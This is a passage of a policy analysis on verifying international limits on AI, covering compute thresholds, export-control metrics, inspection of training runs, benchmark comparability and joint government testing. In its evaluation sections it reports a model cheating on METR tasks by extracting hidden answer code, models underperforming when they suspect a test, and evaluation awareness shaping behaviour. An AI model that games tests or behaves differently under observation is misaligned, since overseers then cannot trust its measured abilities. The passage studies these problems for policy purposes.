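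Scher and colleagues set the line low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. They think that setting it too high could lead to human extinction, whereas setting it too low would only mean losing some useful AI, so they want to err heavily on the low side. This is reasonable if the stakes are as lopsided as they believe. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, or who expects AI to save many lives, could accept a higher line.

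Ignorance also gives negotiators no reason to prefer one low number to another, since it would support 10^23 just as well as 10^24. Scher and colleagues based their figures on experience and practicality. They judge that models trained with about 10^24 FLOP were safe given the algorithms of mid-2025, and they wanted room for algorithms to improve. They chose 10^22 as the monitoring line partly because sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24. They describe all their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

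### How well does compute track capability?

A cap on compute limits capability only as long as a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability. During pretraining, models trained with more compute predict text better, and the relationship is regular enough that developers use it to plan. But the link between compute and capability has weakened in three ways.

As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed compute cap allows more capable models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and the MIRI draft relies on that figure. A developer that needed 10^26 FLOP this year would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. To hold capability constant, governments would have to halve the cap roughly every eight months. The margin that the MIRI draft left for algorithmic improvement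 has probably shrunk already. If the trend has held since August 2025, 10^24 FLOP now achieves about what 4 × 10^24 did then, which is roughly the amount DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

Training can also become more efficient in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. For this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, though such research is much harder to define than FLOP.

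Post-training has further weakened the link between compute and ability, because it can greatly improve a model with little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one form of fine-tuning for the largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on post-training, with disproportionately large gains in reasoning. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. If that becomes normal, a rule that counts only pretraining will miss about half the total. Counting post-training as well would fix the total, but a FLOP used on post-training may still add more ability than one used on pretraining.

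Developers can also spend more compute when running a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. In 2023 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that on some tasks developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the training compute if they spent ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. Training totals leave out this extra compute. A country with many chips could therefore get more out of a model just below a training cap than a country with few. Limits on total computing speed would address this better than limits on training.

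Compute is still a decent guide to who is at the frontier. Leading developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones, so the biggest runs tend to produce the best models. That is enough for the European rule, which only has to pick out models worth examining. A ban meant to stop a particular capability needs compute to track capability more consistently than the evidence shows it does.

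### Export controls kept changing their metric

Western governments have regulated computers by performance scores for decades, and they have repeatedly had to change the score. In 1991 CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to communist countries, adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP). CTP rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and replaced a measure that worked poorly for parallel machines.

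Ordinary computers soon caught up with the thresholds. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to need an export licence for some destinations. The US government kept raising the threshold for countries such as China and Russia, from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. But the MTOPS formula still ranked modern machines poorly, especially once buyers could wire cheap processors together into powerful clusters.

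In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), following an agreement among the countries that coordinate export controls. APP counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited the scientific and weapons simulations that worried governments. It also gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers.

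That choice made APP a poor measure of AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer that APP does not count. In October 2022 the United States began to control AI chips with a new score that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800 in the rule's units. The threshold was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023 the government dropped the speed condition, named the score total processing performance (TPP), and added a test of performance per unit of chip area to stop companies from avoiding the threshold by selling smaller chips.

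Even TPP leaves out memory speed, which helps a chip run finished models. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, scored only about 2,400 but had very fast memory. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it because of its memory and connection speeds, but relented a few months later. APP remains in force for conventional high-performance computers.

The United States replaced the metric in its export controls on computers after about fifteen years, then after about sixteen, and then after one. A treaty on AI would probably need to revise its metric at least as often, since training methods are changing faster than computers did in the 1990s. The controls operated throughout with a metric that everyone knew was flawed, which counts against the idea that a limit needs a good metric first. This is weaker evidence for a treaty between rivals, because China and Russia never had to accept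 the American metric, and the United States could change it without asking them.

### How a rival could check a declared count

Suppose China declares a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and American inspectors want to check it. For the hardware formula, they can count the chips and look up the peak speed of each type. Power meters and network equipment give evidence of how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used. If the developer shows them the sizes of the model and its training data, inspectors can use the model count to make a second estimate. A large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to investigate further.

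Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. The developer would save copies of the partly trained model at regular intervals, and the inspectors would choose one stretch at random, rerun it and compare the result with the next saved copy. Developers who faked records of a smaller run would risk failing this test. Large training runs do not repeat exactly, so the inspectors would need to allow for small differences. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This cruder check could not distinguish cheating from a better algorithm.

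None of this would find an undeclared training run. One way to look for such runs is to track chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for.

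How easily others could find a secret facility depends on where the treaty puts its line, since a lower line takes fewer chips to break. The number of chips below assumes a run of 100 days on H100s at 16 bits and 50% utilisation:

| Line (FLOP) | H100s needed | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 234,000 | An enormous power supply and cooling plant |
| 10^26 | 23,000 | Large cooling equipment that satellites usually detect |
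| 10^25 | 2,300 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 230 | Little: about 100 chips fit in a shipping container |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts of power, and say that a state trying to hide might conceal even more. The estimate comes from open research, so intelligence agencies may do better. A patient cheater could also spread its run over a year and use about a quarter of the chips. On these figures, satellites could help to enforce a cap of 10^26 but would do little to enforce the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. Enforcing that cap would depend on informants, sales records and physical inspection.

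If governments leave the cap alone, efficiency gains allow more capable models under it every year. Lowering the cap to keep pace would mean they could no longer see violations from a distance and would have to ask for more on-site access.

### What inspectors would learn

In August 2026 Mark Daley argued in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and foreign policy, that each step that makes verification more reliable may also expose valuable information. Disputes over inspections had kept underground tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips took part, how the operator connected them and how heavily they were used. The answers could show how quickly a country can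 gather computing power for a crisis, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its training.

Daley expects better AI to make inspections reveal more sensitive information, because the tools that help inspectors detect a forbidden run also help them draw conclusions from harmless records. Even simple, repeated reports that a laboratory has complied could reveal how often it runs experiments. Governments would have to consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later, with better tools.

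Daley's answer is a requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors should receive only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected country should be able to verify what they collected, kept and passed on. Chips that produce a cryptographic proof of the work they did, without revealing it, might eventually provide this. He regards it as conjecture whether any such system would hold up against a determined state. Daley shows that secrecy is a serious problem, but he does not establish how large it is or that engineers cannot reduce it.

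The choice of counting rule affects how much a developer must reveal to inspectors. If the rule excluded abandoned runs, as the Commission's does, the developer would have to show which runs it abandoned, and perhaps why. If the rule included the compute used to make synthetic data, the developer would have to explain how it made the data. These details are among a company's most valuable secrets. A rule that counted every operation on every registered chip would require only chip numbers and running times, and it would be the easiest for two rivals to apply in the same way. But it would also count operations on the chips that answer customers' questions, so it would measure training poorly. Governments could exempt those chips, but inspectors would then have to check what each chip was doing.

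## Why do capability results from different developers not compare?

Training compute is only a proxy, so governments might prefer to limit what models can do. Developers already publish scores from evaluation batteries that cover skills such as mathematics, programming and biology. But a score also depends on the model's settings, the software around it and the scoring method, as the blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains. Developers rarely make all these choices the same way, and the choices can affect scores more than the difference between two models does.

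### From question set to reported score

ARC-AGI-3 is a well-documented example. The nonprofit ARC Prize built it from small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need.

A model's score depends on which questions the tester chooses. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and keeps others back for its leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. Developers have also included different numbers of questions from the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, but OpenAI reported results for 477 of them, while Anthropic used 489 and later all 500. A model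 that solved 80% of the 477 and none of the other 23 would score 76% on the full set.

The tester then needs a harness, the software that passes questions to the model and returns its answers. ARC Prize gave every model the same simple harness. OpenAI noticed that this harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarized old messages instead of deleting them, and ran the public games again. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

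GPT-5.6 Sol's score looked better than the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. But Opus 5's figure is a leaderboard result, and Sol's comes from the public games, which had been easier for Sol even with the official harness. The two numbers therefore don't show which model was better. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings like OpenAI's, provided that testers report them and their cost. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

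The tester also sets how much effort the model puts into reasoning. ARC Prize later ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, both in its standard harness and in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
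| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98% in another. In the standard harness, it did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, so a tester who picks the highest setting will not always get the best score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 made a related mistake. It gave "max" as the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test, and Anthropic corrected this to "high" two days later.

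Access to tools changes scores on tests of knowledge too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 got 57.8% of them right without tools and 63.8% with them, in figures that the software company Vellum reproduced. Tools can also shrink the gap between models. Claude Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools but by only 1.4 points with them.

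The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 only 53% on the same exam. Part of the difference probably comes from refusals. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that divert questions that look risky, for instance about biology, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the exam questions in Artificial Analysis's run. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's launch table combined Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and used asterisks where the safeguards lowered Fable's score.

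Refusals affected scores far more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18%, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell to 94th place, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a model solves each task in a test half the time. It scores 50% if it gets one attempt per task, 87.5% if one success in three attempts is enough, and 12.5% if all three attempts must succeed. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which scoring rule the developer used.

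### Budgets, graders and cheating

For long tasks, testers must also decide how much money to spend. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Three people judge each result, and a project counts as automated if a majority finds the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The judges agree 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs, which helped create the index.

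The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* scores Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. All three worked at a high effort setting, each in its own developer's coding software. But Fable 5 could spend $150 per project, while the others could spend $50. The Center raised Fable's budget because its tokens cost more and it wanted most projects to finish before the money ran out. Fable's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's, so its budget bought 50% more tokens than Opus 4.8's budget did. The Center has not yet studied how scores change with spending, so it is unknown how much of Fable's lead comes from the larger budget.

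In November Anthropic published benchmark results for Claude Fable 5.2, and thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* highlighted the model's large gain on the index. That gain measures improvement in the model only if the budget and the software stayed the same.

The Center also built an automated judge, because human judging is expensive. It tuned the judge on four older models until its verdicts matched the human average of 3.3%. The judge then gave two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scores of 17.9% and 18.8%, more than twice what human judges gave them. If a treaty had capped scores on this index at 10%, both models would have complied under human judging but not under automated judging.

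Even when the questions are identical and the answers objective, graders have to decide how to score incomplete work. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit and 55% without it, as thezvi reported.

Different ways of scoring cheating produced the widest spread in results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.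 METR considered none of these measurements robust. If two developers scored cheating differently, their results for the same model could differ by a factor of more than twenty.

### Equal conditions or best conditions?

Developers could agree on most of these settings if they agreed on what a test is for. A test can compare models under the same conditions, or it can find out what each model can do at its best. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 79% to 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, but Astra leads by 99.9% to 97.7% when each model runs in its provider's harness.

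Testing all models under the same conditions can be unfair, because a harness that suits one company's models can handicap another's. For a limit meant to prevent harm, a model's best performance matters more than its performance under equal conditions, since a criminal or a government with the model would give it the best tools available. But elicitation has no natural end. A tester who fails to draw out a dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough, and the developer usually knows best how to get the most from its own model.

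Elicitation also improves over time. The Center for AI Safety now adds a second agent that criticises the first one's work until the second agent accepts it or the budget runs out, and finds that this improves the results. Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% in an older set-up, so the rise to 8.3% with Opus 4.8 reflects better software as well as a better model.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it gives little detail about what those are (El Filali and Bedar, 2026, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*). Two companies could therefore meet this requirement with quite different tests.

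### Leaked and saturated tests

A test becomes unreliable when its questions or answers enter a model's training data, because the model may then recall what it should have worked out. Outsiders rarely see the training data, so they look for indirect signs. After Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, the researcher Guanghan Ning tried it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reported. Opus 5 identified the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

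Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same type, which could raise a score even if no questions leaked. But his test cannot identify the data Anthropic used, and Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, said the results did not rule out broader gains in reasoning. The evidence for a distorted score is suggestive at best. Even so, a treaty could not rely on a published set of questions, because a developer could deliberately train on them.

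Keeping test questions secret can leave some models without scores. ARC Prize declined to run its private games on Fable 5 because Anthropic stored all prompts for 30 days, and its leaderboard still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for the model.

Tests also stop separating the best models once their scores get too close to the maximum. El Filali and Bedar write that benchmarks once guided progress for years but now reach this saturation within months. In an extreme case, the best ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's *Results* rose from 7.78% on 9 July 2026 to 99.95% on 2 September. Some of that jump came from the change of harness, but Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness was still about eight times the July record. On the older ARC-AGI-1, Fable 5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 all score 98.5%, although the earliest and latest are five months apart.

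A model that scores near 100% on a test could be slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires. The test could not measure further progress, so governments that used it to define a cap would have to replace it regularly and agree each time which score on the new test matched the old cap.

### Tests that outsiders cannot run

Developers increasingly rely on their own tests. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). thezvi noted that the lead shrinks if the tester limits how many reports a model may submit. Anthropic can use these numbers to compare one Claude model with the next because it can hold the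 conditions constant, but they do not show how Mythos compares with a model that Anthropic did not test.

Biological and cyber tests are the hardest to share, though they cover many of the dangers a limit would be meant to prevent. Detailed questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and publishing them would also let developers train on the answers. Independent testers have trouble using even their own questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its questions on biology and cybersecurity. Testing Mythos, which has looser safeguards, requires Anthropic's permission.

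Testers who get special access usually accept conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A rival government would have more reason to doubt a report produced on these terms, even if all its numbers were right.

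### Selective reporting

Developers also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which accused the operator, LM Arena, of letting some large companies test many models privately and withdraw the worse scores. According to BetaKit, a technology news site, the researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 before its release.

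Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 versions can raise a company's published score a lot, even if no version is better than the others. If all 27 are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tested one version and published the result would have no such advantage.

LM Arena denied treating companies unfairly, listed what it called factual errors in the study, and said its policy on private tests had long been public. Cohere is also a competitor, and its own model ranked 19th. But LM Arena changed its rules after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned to please human voters, and said Meta's conduct "did not match what we expect from model providers".

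Companies now want to score well, but a cap would give them a reason to score low. How they report results today is therefore little guide to how far they would go to keep a score down.

### Models that recognise a test

A low score is reliable only if the model did its best. Researchers have found that some models can perform below their ability when they have a reason to, so a test may understate what a model can do. This is harder to rule out when a model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it may then act differently than it does in ordinary use.

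Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness by examining models' internal states during simulated conversations that test their conduct. A judge found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the results for evaluation awareness.

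These audits concern conduct, but suspicion can also lower a capability score. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending business. The company reported that Fable 5.2 suspected suppliers' failures and customers' complaints of being traps. The model placed small orders without bulk discounts, which Andon Labs thinks partly explains its disappointing result. Poor negotiating and trouble with memory also contributed.

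Comparisons between models are unreliable when some are more aware than others that they are being tested. If two models are equally able but only one suspects a test, that one may score lower. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has acknowledged that its latest models' frequent suspicion of being tested makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Developers' danger thresholds

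Even identical scores would lead to different decisions, because companies draw their danger lines in different places. Most large developers have a safety framework, a document that specifies when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' thresholds for help with biological weapons in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It found broad agreement that the danger lies in significantly helping people with little expertise. The details differ:

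| Company and label | Who receives the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Non-experts | "Material uplift", enough to reliably make and deploy a weapon | Public research and tools |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science background, funding and up to a year | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with few resources | "Significantly assist", with a substantial increase in their ability to cause mass casualties | None given |
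| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Public research and tools |
| Microsoft, High | People with a science education (known threats) or experts (novel threats) | "Meaningful uplift" | None given |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |

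None of the companies defines "significant", "material" or "meaningful" numerically. The Forum warned that this subjectivity may make it hard to establish comparable benchmarks across organisations.

The choice of baseline alone can decide the outcome. Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% with those of 2023, 35% with today's public tools and 40% with a new model. The model adds 30 percentage points by OpenAI's 2021 baseline, 20 by Anthropic's 2023 baseline and 5 by Amazon's baseline of today's public tools. The Forum also points out that when the baseline moves with the available tools, each new model can seem to add little even while the total danger grows.

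Risk labels are equally misleading. Microsoft's "Critical" level includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon. OpenAI rates helping novices create known threats as only "High", and rates a model "Critical" only if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or carry out the whole production cycle without people. The same model could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and High at OpenAI. OpenAI's "novice" also has some technical background, and so is closer to Microsoft's "medium-skilled" person than to its "low-skilled" one.

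Companies have revised their frameworks since then, but the problem persists. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" from signatories (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

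Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show that a measurement may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Expert graders estimated that reproducing some teams' biology reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi wrote that this judgement was probably right, but that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have changed it.

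A numerical threshold does not always make it clear whether a developer has met it. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's research progress, and concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that level. A few days earlier, METR had estimated the acceleration from a newer internal model at 1.88 times, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that it had met the threshold, because the rule also covers acceleration it expects from future models. If one company can reach both conclusions within days, two rival governments could easily disagree over the same evidence.

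### Would a ranking be enough?

Scores that disagree can still rank models similarly. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge inflated the newest models' scores more than twofold, yet its ranking was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (identical rankings would give 1). Drawing on experience with image recognition tests, El Filali and Bedar regard stable rankings across many evaluations as the only robust signal.

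Rankings are less reliable when models score close together, as leading models often do. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% (15 of 240 projects) and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% (20 projects), a gap that chance could easily produce. Fable 5.2 and Astra swap ranks depending on the harness used to test them. Averaging many tests would make the ranking steadier, but it could hide differences in the one ability the parties most want to control, such as designing pathogens.

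A rough ranking is enough for some rules. Governments could require extra testing for the five highest-ranked models, much as the EU uses compute to pick out models that deserve scrutiny. A cap needs more than a ranking, because some model always comes first, whether or not it is dangerous, and the ranking would stay the same if every model's abilities doubled.

Governments could turn a ranking into a cap by choosing an existing model as a fixed reference and forbidding anyone to build a better one. Testers would then only have to decide whether a new model beats the reference, without agreeing on what any score means. But developers would build models as close to the limit as they could, so the most important comparisons would be between nearly equal models, which are the hardest to rank. The parties would have to specify the same harness, budget and secret questions for every test, and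 let each other's testers use them. They could allow for error by banning only models that clearly beat the reference, but developers could then go slightly past it.

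## Can joint testing make evaluations comparable?

Any capability cap would raise the problem of getting testers in different countries to run the same test in the same way. A group of governments has been working on this since 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and no Chinese institute has taken part in the Network's joint exercises, though some members test Chinese models.

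The members founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and confirmed its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and its focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting. Other bodies had already dropped "safety" from their names, as MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* noted. The British institute had become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to test it, so the narrower purpose may help keep the group together.

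### Same model, same test, different scores

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its weights are public, so all three could run the same model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

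| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Instructions on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores were more than five points apart. They exchanged code and transcripts and found that the gap arose because their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and cut off long reasoning at different lengths. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% once the teams had addressed these differences.

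The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, perhaps because the British team had chosen different worked examples. If a treaty had capped scores on this test at 95%, the model's score would have been within the cap in the British results but above it in the American and Singaporean ones.

The gap on SQuAD was larger. It was measured in F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. There was no error to fix, as the American team had spent more time improving its prompts. The institutes responded by discussing the spread of scores across the different approaches, but a cap requires a single number. The parties could agree to use the highest score that any of them obtains, since that is the best evidence of what the model can do. But a country that wanted a rival's model banned would then have a reason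 to keep trying new prompts to push the model's score over the cap.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second joint exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not among the listed participants in that exercise or in the third, which the Network published on 17 July 2025 (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)).

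The third exercise tested agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the first, testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. Two other models graded the results, and people then graded them independently. Depending on the language, one automated grader disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the people, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

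Human graders also disagreed because some tasks raised questions with no clear right answer, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Low ability could also look like good behaviour. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not operate the tools. The Canadian team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

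In the second part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles called Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They started from the same settings and varied one at a time. Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools made no significant difference. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. With the starting settings, Model E solved about 67% of the Intercode tasks but about 10% of the Cybench tasks.

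Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, made Model E do much worse but hardly affected Model F. Seah and colleagues think this is because other settings limited Model F's randomness. (Their closing list of lessons contradicts this analysis by attributing the drop to Model F.) Two institutes that used the same temperature could therefore still treat two models unequally.

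Giving a model more tokens did not always help. Model E ran out of tokens on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Ten attempts per task were hardly more informative than five. But a single attempt would have given little information about many tasks, since Model F had both successes and failures on 57% of the Intercode tasks.

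The testers also found faults in the tests. One Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Such faults make a model look weaker than it is, so a government testing its own country's model under a cap would have little reason to look for them.

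### What the members have agreed

At San Diego the members agreed on eight principles, which they published in February 2026 along with the questions still open (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the principles. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start and choose settings that match that purpose, whether it is to find a model's best or ordinary performance. They should check transcripts for faults, report the uncertainty in their results, and consider different languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each test separately, contain enough detail for others to repeat it, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow.

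The open questions are closer to what a treaty would have to settle. The members did not agree on whether every test should be tied to a specific way harm could happen, what to prioritise when money and time are short, or how flexible a standard report should be. They also left open how to test a whole system instead of just the model inside it, and how much testers should reveal about their methods when the details could help someone misuse a model.

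The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science went further in July 2026 with its *Best Practice* document, released around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but allows them to use different prompts and settings for different models if they want to find out what each can do.

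The document gives its most precise advice on overfitting, which happens when testers adjust their prompts until a model does well on one set of questions. It recommends trying out prompts on roughly 70% to 80% of the questions and calculating the final score only from the rest. It also recommends recording which company's servers ran the model and whether the model's safeguards were on, since the same model can have different abilities depending on the provider.

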